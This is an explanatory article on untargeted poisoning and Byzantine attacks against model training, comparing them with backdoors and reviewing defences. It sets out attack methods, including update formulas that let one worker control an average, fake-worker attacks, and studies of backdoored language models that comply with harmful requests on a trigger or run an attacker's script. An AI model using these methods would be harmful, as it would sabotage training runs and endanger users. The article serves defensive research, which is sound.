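# Untargeted poisoning and Byzantine attacks that lower a model's accuracy during training

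## How a model is trained on other people's data and machines

Untargeted poisoning is an attack during training that aims to make a machine-learning model less accurate on ordinary inputs or unable to learn at all. Because the harm is general, researchers also call it an availability attack or an indiscriminate attack. An attacker can corrupt the training examples or, where many parties share the work of training, send false results into the shared computation. Computer scientists call a participant who may send anything, through malice or malfunction, a Byzantine worker. A backdoor attack can interfere with training in the same ways, but it leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears.

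Outsiders can interfere with training because developers train large models on text and images that other people made, and in some projects on computers that other people own. How much damage an outsider can do depends largely on which step of the training computation uses their contribution.

### One step of training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

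Each step of a large training run computes the gradient from a batch of examples rather than all the data, so the gradient is only an estimate. Honest estimates from different batches vary around the true value, which can make a false update hard to distinguish from an honest one.

When n workers share the job, the step takes the form that Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, give it:

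θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γ · F(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Here θ(t) stands for the weights at step t, γ for the learning rate (which scales how far the weights move), and gᵢ for the update from worker i. F is the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the workers' updates into one. The new weights are the old weights minus the learning rate times the combined update. Ordinary training uses the plain average for F. A long run repeats this step many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a calculated figure of about 235,000 steps for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters.

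Most large runs use the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW instead of subtracting the raw gradient. For every parameter, these optimizers keep two running averages, one of recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares, and compute each update from both. These averages make up the optimizer state. With a common setting, the momentum keeps nine tenths of its value at each step, so a single gradient's contribution takes 22 steps to fall below a tenth of its initial size. A bad gradient therefore keeps affecting the weights for a while after it arrives, and the changes it has already made to them do not fade on their own.

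A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. According to *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints quickly, it includes the parameters, the optimizer state, the position in the data stream and the learning-rate schedule. *Goku* (2025), a report on a video-generating model, adds the state of the random-number generators, which engineers need to replay a stretch of training exactly, and lists malicious attacks among the problems that such a replay helps to debug. Optimizer state takes up most of the space. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, measured 13 GB of parameters and 82 GB of optimizer state, and they stress that a run cannot restart successfully without the optimizer state. A file of published weights is therefore a poor substitute for a checkpoint.

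Operators save checkpoints mainly to recover from hardware failures. The cluster described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) typically saves one every five minutes, so a crash loses at most five minutes of work. Operators notice a crash immediately, but if an attack runs for a day before anyone notices, all the checkpoints saved that day contain the damage. A checkpoint is clean only if it was saved before any hostile contribution entered the run.

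### Three ways in

In central training, a single company or laboratory owns the machines, but the data comes from outside. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how the operator feeds vast amounts of scraped internet data into the model, while the chips analyse a batch, improve the weights slightly and pass the change on to one another. Meta trained Llama 3 405B this way on 16,384 processors. An outsider cannot send updates to such a run, but can publish text or images where the data collector will pick them up. Publishing them takes no permission, and the operator has no list of contributors to vet.

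In federated learning, many devices or institutions, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its own data. In every round, a server sends out the current weights, each worker trains on its own data, and the server combines the updates that come back. This arrangement is meant to protect privacy, but that privacy also makes it hard to defend, because the operator cannot inspect the examples behind an update. An attacker who controls a worker controls both its data and the update it sends. Honest workers also hold different kinds of data, a condition known as heterogeneity. One hospital may treat children and another the elderly, so their updates differ, and an unusual update is only weak evidence of an attack.

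In the newest setting, strangers contribute computing power over the internet to train a language model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that participants could join and leave freely, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). The organisers chose the text and assigned portions of it to the participants. Because strangers do the computation in this setting, the organisers have to check whether they really did the work.

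Slow home and office connections shape what such a worker sends. Exchanging gradients at every step would take far too long, so each Covenant worker copied the shared weights, took 30 ordinary AdamW steps alone, and reported the difference:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

where θ is the shared model at the start of the round and θᵣ is worker r's version at the end of it. The worker then compressed the difference. Out of every 4,096 numbers it sent the 64 largest, at two bits each, and kept the remainder in a local buffer to add to the next round's difference. The participants averaged the compressed differences and subtracted the average, times a learning rate, from θ. This is the training step from before with a difference in weights in the place of a gradient. (The run also scored the submissions and rescaled them before averaging.) At the batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues give, one such update condenses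 the work on nearly 12 million tokens, and the other participants see only the compressed result. The buffer and the AdamW state, meanwhile, sit on the contributors' own machines.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest open training runs used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models, but that the open runs were growing about twentyfold a year.

### Whole models and slices of models

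Covenant-72B used data parallelism, in which each worker holds the entire model, processes its own batches and sends an update. Federated learning normally works the same way. One advantage for a defender is that all the updates cover the same parameters, so the aggregation rule can compare them before changing the model. The drawback is the amount of hardware each participant needs, which Lidin and colleagues expected to be at least eight top-end data-centre processors.

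Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part in training by splitting the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Each worker holds one stage. It receives intermediate results, called activations, from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes new activations on. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients with respect to the activations pass back through the stages in reverse order, and each worker uses them to compute the gradients for its own layers.

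In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way over 40 days with 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Their pipeline had seven stages, and many workers held copies of each. Coordinating machines called trainers sent every example through one worker per stage. Every 20 steps, the workers within a stage averaged their weights to keep the copies from drifting apart.

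A hostile worker in such a system can submit false weights to the average within its stage, which is much the same problem as in data parallelism. It can also return false activations or false activation gradients. Averaging does not protect against this, because only one worker per stage handles a given example and the next worker computes directly on whatever it receives. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that a small corruption in an early stage can also grow as it passes through later layers and cross a detection threshold only several stages later, making an honest worker look faulty.

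Under the rules in *Agora*, a newcomer can affect the model through its activations before it can do so through its weights. A new contributor loads a checkpoint from cloud storage, which is usually out of date by the time it has downloaded. For the next 400 steps, the newcomer only takes in the stage's averaged weights. For another 100 steps, it processes real examples, but its own weights are still excluded from the average. Avraham and colleagues designed this delay to keep out stale weights. The delay also keeps out a new attacker's weights, but the attacker's activations already flow into the model during the last 100 steps.

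### Why "Byzantine"

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which studies how a reliable computer system can cope with components that send conflicting information to different parts of it. The paper compares these components to traitors among a group of generals who are camped around an enemy city and must agree on a plan by messenger. Lamport later recalled that the generals in the first title were Albanian, until Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

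The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". With three generals, one traitor can defeat any procedure. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat", one of the two is lying and the lieutenant cannot tell which. In general, when senders fully control the content of their messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal.

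The analysis does not depend on why a general misbehaves. Lamport and colleagues distinguish between causes only when they discuss signing messages. A simple arithmetical signature is enough against "Random Malfunction", because a broken processor could forge it only by chance. Against "Malicious Intelligence", such as a person using a working processor to cause disruption, the signature must withstand cryptographic attack. A procedure that tolerates arbitrary messages handles both kinds of failure, so "Byzantine" came to describe both. A graphics card that keeps running but returns wrong numbers is therefore a Byzantine worker, even in a data centre with no attacker. Tolerating arbitrary failures takes a lot of resources, and Lamport and colleagues saw only one way to reduce them, which is to make assumptions about the kind of failure that can occur.

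Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea of Byzantine faults to the training step and started the field that studies them there. They assume a reliable server and n workers, up to f of which may send any vector, knowing what everyone else has sent. They mention stalled processes and biases in how the data are spread among the machines as everyday causes. Including such biases is awkward, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would then resemble a faulty worker.

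The threshold here is one half rather than two-thirds, because the workers, unlike the generals, have a trusted central party, the server. Boudou and colleagues note that once half or more of the workers misbehave, no method can in general guarantee a good model for the honest ones.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training examples but leaves the training procedure alone. The machine that processes those examples computes correctly, whether the operator or the attacker runs it. Update poisoning, which much of the literature calls model poisoning, means sending a false update to a shared training run, whether or not the update was computed from data. Malicious Byzantine workers carry out this second kind of attack.

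An attacker who poisons updates has more options than one who poisons data. A dishonest worker could send any update that bad data could produce, as well as many vectors that no data could produce. Boudou and colleagues also distinguish the attacks by timing. In their model, the data poisoner must choose the bad examples before training starts, while the Byzantine worker can watch the training and adapt.

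Boudou and colleagues also compared the damage that data poisoners and Byzantine workers can do. Earlier theory had found similar guarantees against both for how well the model fits the honest workers' training data. Boudou and colleagues studied performance on new data through uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example is replaced. For convex losses (a simpler class than those of neural networks) and one strong aggregation rule, f data poisoners among n workers worsen stability by a term of order f/(n−f). With Byzantine workers, the term can reach the order of √(f/(n−2f)). As f approaches half of n, the data-poisoning term levels off near one, while the Byzantine term grows without limit. Their proof of the Byzantine lower bound requires at least a third of the workers to be hostile, so the size of the gap is less certain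 for smaller minorities.

Under plain averaging, though, a single hostile worker is enough. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₙ, of which the average is the case where each weight equals 1/n. Let U be any result that the last worker wants. The worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the honest updates cancel, leaving exactly U. The server could defeat the trick by setting λₙ to zero, if it knew which worker to exclude. An attacker who cannot see the other updates loses this precision but can still send a vector large enough to swamp them. Recruiting more honest workers does not help, since the attacker only has to scale the false update up in proportion.

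## How degrading a model differs from planting a backdoor

An attacker who wants to degrade a model wants it to get ordinary inputs wrong, while one who plants a backdoor wants it to get them right, because an operator who sees a bad model will repair or discard it, and this may remove the backdoor too. Most of the other differences between the two attacks follow from this one.

### The two objectives

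Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, surveyed more than 100 papers on poisoning and cast the attacks as optimization problems with two levels. On the inner level, the developer trains the model without knowing that poisoned examples P have joined the clean examples D:

θ*(P) = the weights θ that minimise the training loss on D ∪ P

On the outer level, the attacker chooses P with the result of that training in mind. Let V be a set of clean examples held back from training, and L the loss. By the survey's definitions, an untargeted attacker has to

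choose P to maximise L(V; θ*(P))

and a backdoor attacker has to

choose P to minimise L(V; θ*(P)) + L(Vₜ; θ*(P))

where Vₜ is a set of examples that carry the trigger, paired with the output the attacker wants. The term L(V) appears in both problems, but the untargeted attacker pushes it up and the backdoor attacker pushes it down. Operators track much the same quantity, under the name validation loss, to see whether training is going well. The backdoor attacker therefore wants the same loss curve as the operator, while the degrader can succeed only by spoiling it.

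Attackers who send false updates work one round at a time. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of attacks on federated learning, have all the hostile workers in a round send the same false update u:

choose u to maximise ‖ mean(honest updates) − F(u, …, u, honest updates) ‖

The attacker tries to maximize the distance between the step that honest workers would have produced and the step that the aggregation rule F produces. The formula uses this distance in place of accuracy, on the assumption that a model pushed far from its honest path will get worse.

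A backdoor attacker also has to control where the model ends up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences in federated learning, describe a well-known method called model replacement. The hostile worker trains its own copy of the model on the loss

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

where L_class measures errors on the attacker's examples, L_ano measures how unusual the resulting model looks, and α sets the balance between them. The worker then multiplies its update by n/η, the number of participants divided by the server's learning rate, so that averaging does not dilute it. This is close to the arithmetic by which one worker can dictate the result of a plain average, with a backdoored model as the chosen result.

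If training uses a robust aggregation rule, an attacker who wants to lower the model's accuracy and one who wants to plant a backdoor must both make each update look normal under that rule. Only the backdoor attacker also needs the finished model to pass evaluation.

| | Untargeted poisoning | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | High loss on ordinary inputs | A chosen output when the trigger appears, and low loss otherwise |
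| Measure of success | Fall in clean accuracy, or failure to learn | Share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen output |
| Effect on clean accuracy | Anything from a slight fall to a useless model | None, if the attack goes well |
| Need for stealth | Until the damage is done | Through training, testing and use |
| Moment of harm | During training, and in all later use if the operator releases the model | After release, when the trigger appears |
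| Likely motives | Hurting a competitor, disabling a filter, vandalism | Taking over users' machines, stealing private prompts, getting round safety training |
| What stays in the model | Generally worse weights | A hidden response to the trigger |

A model can degrade without being attacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a detector cannot distinguish an untargeted attack from an arbitrary system failure.

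### Availability and integrity

Security specialists separate attacks on availability, which deny a service to its legitimate users, from attacks on integrity, which make the system misbehave without disrupting it. Shejwalkar and colleagues say an attack violates availability if the model gets unaltered inputs wrong, and integrity if someone has to alter an input first. They also call an attack discriminate if it affects only a specific set or class of inputs, and indiscriminate otherwise. The error is specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and generic if any wrong answer will do.

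Untargeted poisoning is an indiscriminate availability attack with generic errors. A backdoor with an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, is an indiscriminate integrity attack. It is indiscriminate because any input can carry the pattern, and it is an integrity attack because somebody has to add the pattern to cause the error. Backdoors with naturally occurring triggers are harder to classify. If a model misclassifies cars photographed against a striped background, the attack is discriminate, and an innocent user can set it off with an unaltered photograph.

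*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current US reference from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives each class of attack a code. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it classifies data poisoning (NISTAML.013) and model poisoning (NISTAML.011), which includes update poisoning, as availability attacks. Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) and model poisoning with a specific aim (NISTAML.026) are integrity attacks.

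NIST's separate list for generative systems, which include language models, fits shared training less well. Its availability attacks include data poisoning but not model poisoning, which appears only among supply-chain attacks. The operator of an open language-model run would have to use a code from the predictive list to report a flood of false updates. Since June 2025, the web page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has carried a notice of an error on the report page that contains most of these codes, so anyone who writes them into a policy should check for a correction.

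### What the loss curve reveals

Two attacks on pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers, show how much the attacker's objective matters. In both, the attacker controls a single stage of the pipeline. Lu and colleagues (2024) used that stage to ruin the model by flipping the signs of the activations it passed forward and sending noise backward. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) observe that an operator would easily notice such an attack from the model's performance, but might not find out who was responsible.

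Their own attack, from April 2026, aimed to plant a backdoor. The shared run fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second. Before the run, the attacker took the public base model, froze the other three stages and trained its stage to answer harmful requests that ended in the word SUDO and to refuse them otherwise. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gave the changes that would install the backdoor. During the shared run, the attacker added a tenth of those changes to its stage every 25 steps, ten times in all.

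The validation loss was almost the same as in a clean run. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model answered 94% of harmful requests, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. The experiment covered one small model, and the attacker had to know the base model and which layers it would hold. Even so, the attack worked without the attacker seeing the training text or the model's output in readable form.

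An attacker who degrades a model cannot hide the damage from a careful operator the way a backdoor attacker can, and so must rely on speed, subtlety or persistence. A fast attack ruins the weights before anyone reacts. But an operator who notices quickly can go back to a recent checkpoint, so speed helps mainly against operators who check rarely.

Subtle attacks can go unnoticed because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without them. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting-recognition task where honest federated training reaches 85% accuracy. If an attack holds the model to between 78% and 82%, the operator may conclude that the method can do no better. They suggest that a malicious company could use such small losses, which affect most users and all kinds of input, to gain an advantage over a competitor.

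An attacker can also try to wear the operator down. After each visible incident, the operator has to diagnose the problem, roll back to the last clean checkpoint and lose the computation done since. Ersoy and colleagues warn that the operator may see the damage but be unable to identify the worker responsible. In that case, the same attacker can come back after every restart.

### How much poison each attacker needs

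In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning up to that time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times.

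Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when the words are improbable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

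The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

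This denial-of-service attack is a backdoor. In Anthropic's published charts, the perplexity of continuations without the trigger stays low and flat throughout training, so the result does not estimate how many documents would make a model worse in general. The attack still blurs the line between availability and integrity, because a website owner could put the trigger on its pages to stop language models from using them. A user whose chatbot retrieved such a page would lose the service without typing the trigger.

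In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured poison as a share of the data. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into chatbots with standard, clean training, using supervised fine-tuning on good answers and preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. In their denial-of-service attack, the poisoned documents imitated chats in which the assistant answered a trigger with random characters. The finished chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, but without the trigger they were indistinguishable from clean models on the same measure. The attack still worked when 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

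Degrading a model through its data usually takes much more poisoned data than planting a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that flipping the labels of training examples, the simplest untargeted attack, may require a large percentage of poisoned examples. This is probably because every clean example pushes the model back towards correct behaviour on ordinary inputs, so the poisoned examples have to outweigh a good part of the dataset. Adding more clean text does little to correct a backdoor, because that text almost never contains the trigger.

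How much an attacker must control also depends on how they reach the training run. If the server simply averages the workers' updates, one malicious worker can carry out either attack alone. If the server uses a robust aggregation rule, untargeted attacks on federated learning usually require a large percentage of the workers, according to NIST. Attackers who poison data must first get their text into the training set, an obstacle Anthropic considers more important than the exact number of documents.

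### What remains after the attack stops

An attacker who wants to keep a model's accuracy low tends to have to attack repeatedly. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that the effect of data poisoned once, before federated training begins, may quickly fade, while an attacker who keeps sending false updates can lower accuracy for the whole run. Repeated attacks give the operator more chances to notice. Any damage still present when training ends remains in the released model.

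Backdoors vary in how long they last. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors planted through federated updates disappear unless the hostile workers keep taking part, but they last longer in parameters that honest training seldom changes. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a trigger for extracting private prompts survived the model's conversion to a chatbot, while a trigger for answering harmful requests did not.

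How a backdoor is planted can matter as much as the attacker's goal. In the pipeline attack, Ersoy and colleagues added the changes in ten small portions, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts after a final round of safety training. When they added all the changes at the start of fine-tuning instead, the same safety training erased the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, give evidence that a backdoor can persist through later clean training. They built agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% was poison, and then put them through three further stages of clean training. Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change,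 which mentioned that a certain situation calls for a certain command. That command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

A file path containing the word "anthropic" was the most effective trigger. With it, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of symbols. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The backdoor was also hard to trigger at that point because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged only after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, so an operator could test the pretrained model, find no backdoor, and still release a dangerous agent.

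These file paths also weaken the NIST taxonomy's assumption that backdoor attackers must control both the training data and the inputs the model later receives, because here the victim's own request supplies the trigger.

### Defences against both attackers

Some precautions work against both kinds of attack. Recording where data came from and restricting who may change it makes either kind of poison harder to introduce. Limiting the size of each update weakens both the huge vector that wrecks an average and the scaled-up update that replaces a model. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks in federated learning, lists the median, the trimmed mean and Krum among the defences against backdoors, although other researchers developed these robust aggregation rules against untargeted attacks.

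A rule's appearance on both lists is weak evidence that it works against both attackers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that researchers often test defences against false updates only on false updates, and defences against poisoned data only on poisoned data. Since false updates mostly serve untargeted attacks and poisoned data mostly serves targeted ones, a defence with good published results may never have been tested against the other attacker. An operator should check which attacks a rule was tested on before relying on it against both.

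Another defence trains several models on separate portions of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so that a poisoned example can influence only one model. Vassilev and colleagues list versions of this defence against both degradation and backdoors. Training many models is practical for a small classifier but hardly so for a large language model.

Screening the training data for unusual examples can also help against both attacks, but it works best when a fairly large fraction of the data is poisoned. It is therefore much more useful against attempts to degrade a model, which generally take more poison, than against a backdoor planted with 250 documents among hundreds of millions of ordinary ones.

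Monitoring the validation loss helps mainly against degradation. So does a screening method called Reject On Negative Impact, which rejects a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. A backdoor example can pass that test because it need not lower accuracy. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes a backdoor only if the operator learns that it exists and roughly when it entered the model.

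Other methods make sense only against backdoors. Defenders can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably changes the model's answers, or inspect a trained model for signs of tampering and then prune or retrain it. A model that performs badly on everything has no trigger to find. NIST cautions that most of these methods were designed for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns, which are very different from a trigger such as a file path that an agent encounters while working.

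### Whether visible attacks are the lesser threat

Untargeted attacks are arguably less worrying than backdoors because operators can see them. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, and Ersoy and colleagues use the same argument to distinguish their backdoor from the earlier pipeline attack. NIST's reason is that such attacks cause a large degradation, so the argument does not cover an attacker who settles for a small one. To notice a loss of three points, an operator must know what the model should have scored, and operators rarely train the same large model twice.

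Some attacks cause harm without a trigger but barely change a model's average performance. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one product over another, or to give wrong answers to factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The bias persisted after the models were turned into chatbots and affected anyone who asked about the chosen subjects. Both taxonomies would class this as targeted poisoning because it affects only selected questions, and a validation loss averaged over all subjects is a poor way to detect it.

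A successful backdoor can still do more damage per incident than any fall in accuracy. For example, a backdoor that makes an agent run a stranger's script gives that stranger control of the user's machine. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that untargeted attackers who controlled a realistic share of the workers did little harm to large federated systems that used simple robust aggregation rules. A backdoor therefore deserves more concern when a model is about to be released.

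During training, a degrader can be a greater threat than a backdoor attacker, especially in a run open to strangers. The backdoor attacker needs the run to succeed, whereas the degrader can use up its computing budget or prevent it from producing a usable model. The operator may see the damage on the loss curve but be unable to stop it without finding the worker responsible.

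## Estimating what an attacker controls and how much harm follows

One false update can ruin a plain average, but an operator still has to decide how much protection is worthwhile. That depends on what share of the workers or data an attacker could plausibly control, whether the attacker could alter updates or only the examples used to compute them, how much of the training they could observe, and whether they could add fake participants. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the danger largely because they made different assumptions about these factors.

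### Two attackers and their costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues classified poisoning attacks on federated learning by whether the attacker alters data or updates, whether the attacker can read the current model, and whether the attack happens once or repeatedly. Of the eight combinations, they consider only two practical. In one, a data poisoner corrupts the examples on some devices before training starts and never sees the model. In the other, an update poisoner breaks into devices, reads the model whenever the server sends it to one of them, and replies with a new false update.

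They dismiss most of the other combinations because an attacker has to break into a device to read the model during training. The app makes its predictions with a separate copy of the model, so querying the app reveals nothing about the one being trained. An attacker who had broken into a device would send false updates instead of falsifying data.

By one estimate, a data poisoner could control up to about 0.1% of the workers in a large deployment, and an update poisoner up to about 0.01%. These figures are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions with specialists. Earlier studies of attacks typically assumed that 20% to 50% of the workers were hostile, in runs with 50 to 100 workers.

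Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical device costs about $25, which means buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, at a cost of $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and keep rewriting the malicious code as the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that engineers with those skills could make money by stealing logins or committing bank fraud instead. An insider at the company that makes the app might control a double-digit percentage of installations, but could probably also take over the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

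When a company trains a model centrally on web text, an outside attacker works by poisoning the data, so the share to estimate is the fraction of training examples the attacker controls. The attacker normally has to publish those examples without seeing the model they will affect.

### What the production experiments found

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both attackers against a server that took a plain average of the workers' updates. They used many more workers than earlier studies had, and three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes). The data poisoners flipped the labels of their examples. The update poisoners trained the model to do worse, then multiplied the resulting update by a very large constant, such as 10²⁰.

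| | FEMNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Workers drawn per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy with 0.1% of workers sending updates from false data | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with 0.01% of workers sending false updates | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in production. Their results support this for false data, but the conclusion is too generous for false updates, which lowered accuracy by ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. They also argue that a loss of a few points would matter to a company with competitors.

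The FEMNIST result is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues report losses of about two points for false updates and five for false data, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. The model still learns in both versions, but the more harmful attack differs between them. The percentages are also hard to interpret on the smaller datasets, because 0.01% of the stated population is half a worker on Purchase and a tenth of a worker on CIFAR10.

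The data attack was unrealistically strong in one respect. Each hostile worker trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an honest one had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. With up to 1% of workers hostile, the loss of accuracy on both datasets was negligible even when each hostile worker had 1,000 times as much data as an honest one. Limiting how many examples each worker may use is therefore a simple defence, although it does nothing against a worker who makes up an update without training.

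At the shares of hostile workers that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, replacing the average with a robust rule reduced the accuracy loss to one point or less on all three datasets. One of these rules only limits the size of each update, and it did about as well as the more elaborate ones. They also ran the strongest update attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the workers hostile. The model then lost less than five points of accuracy with the size limit and none with the two other rules they tried.

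Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered federated learning among up to about 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, that all take part in every round. In a test with 50 institutions, false data from a small share of their customers or patients had a negligible effect, even under plain averaging. They did not test false updates in this setting. They argue that to send them, an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and stay there, or persuade one to breach its contract. This argument is plausible for a consortium of banks, but less so where the members compete and one of them would gain from a worse shared model.

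### How often the server draws a hostile worker

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of plain averaging to sampling. In a large deployment, the server asks only a few workers for an update in each round, and a hostile worker can do nothing until it is drawn. If a share p of the workers is hostile and the server draws k of them at random, the chance that a round contains at least one hostile worker is

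1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of clients are hostile and 50 are drawn at random each round, the chance of drawing at least one hostile client is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, so plain averaging would be exposed in about 40% of rounds. If 0.01% are hostile, the chance is about 0.5%, or two or three rounds in a run of 500.

Two or three rounds are still enough to ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that a single false update stops a plainly averaged model from learning any further, and over 500 rounds the chance of drawing a hostile worker at least once is about 92%. The FEMNIST model still reached 73.4%, probably in large part because they scored each run by the best accuracy it reached in any round. A model that climbed to 73% and then collapsed would still score 73%.

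This measure suits an operator who tests the model after every round and can go back to the best version, but it is of little use to one who releases whatever the last round produces. Cao and Gong, whose attack is described below, similarly object that a security claim has to cover the worst case. A single hostile worker selected near the end of training can badly damage the model and leave no time for recovery, however unlikely that is.

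Robust rules tolerate a limited number of hostile workers, so the operator also needs to know how many could appear in the same round. In the 1% example, a round contains 0.5 hostile workers on average, but about one round in 70 contains three or more, which is at least 6% of that round's updates. If the operator sets a rule's tolerance from the average share alone, hostile workers will exceed it in some rounds.

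### Fake participants

All these numbers are based on the assumption that every worker is a real device, as Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly state. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, drop this assumption. Free emulators can run many simulated Android phones on one computer, and the attacker has full control of each of them, with no anti-malware software to evade. The drawback is that a fake phone has no real user's data, so the attacker cannot work out what an honest update would look like. Cao and Gong's attack needs only the models that the server sends out. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random weights, and in every round t each fake worker sends

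gₜ = λ(w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current shared model and λ a large number, a million in most of the experiments. Each update pulls the shared model towards the useless one.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine workers on Purchase and two sets of small images. Under plain averaging, ten fake workers reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on all three. They also tested the trimmed mean, a robust rule that discards the most extreme values, and set it up with the exact number of fakes. Accuracy on Purchase still fell by 32 points with 100 fakes and by 49 with 250. Sampling only 1% of the workers in each round, instead of using all of them, made little difference. On one of the image sets, limiting the size of updates before trimming them helped somewhat, but the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% for a model that was not attacked.

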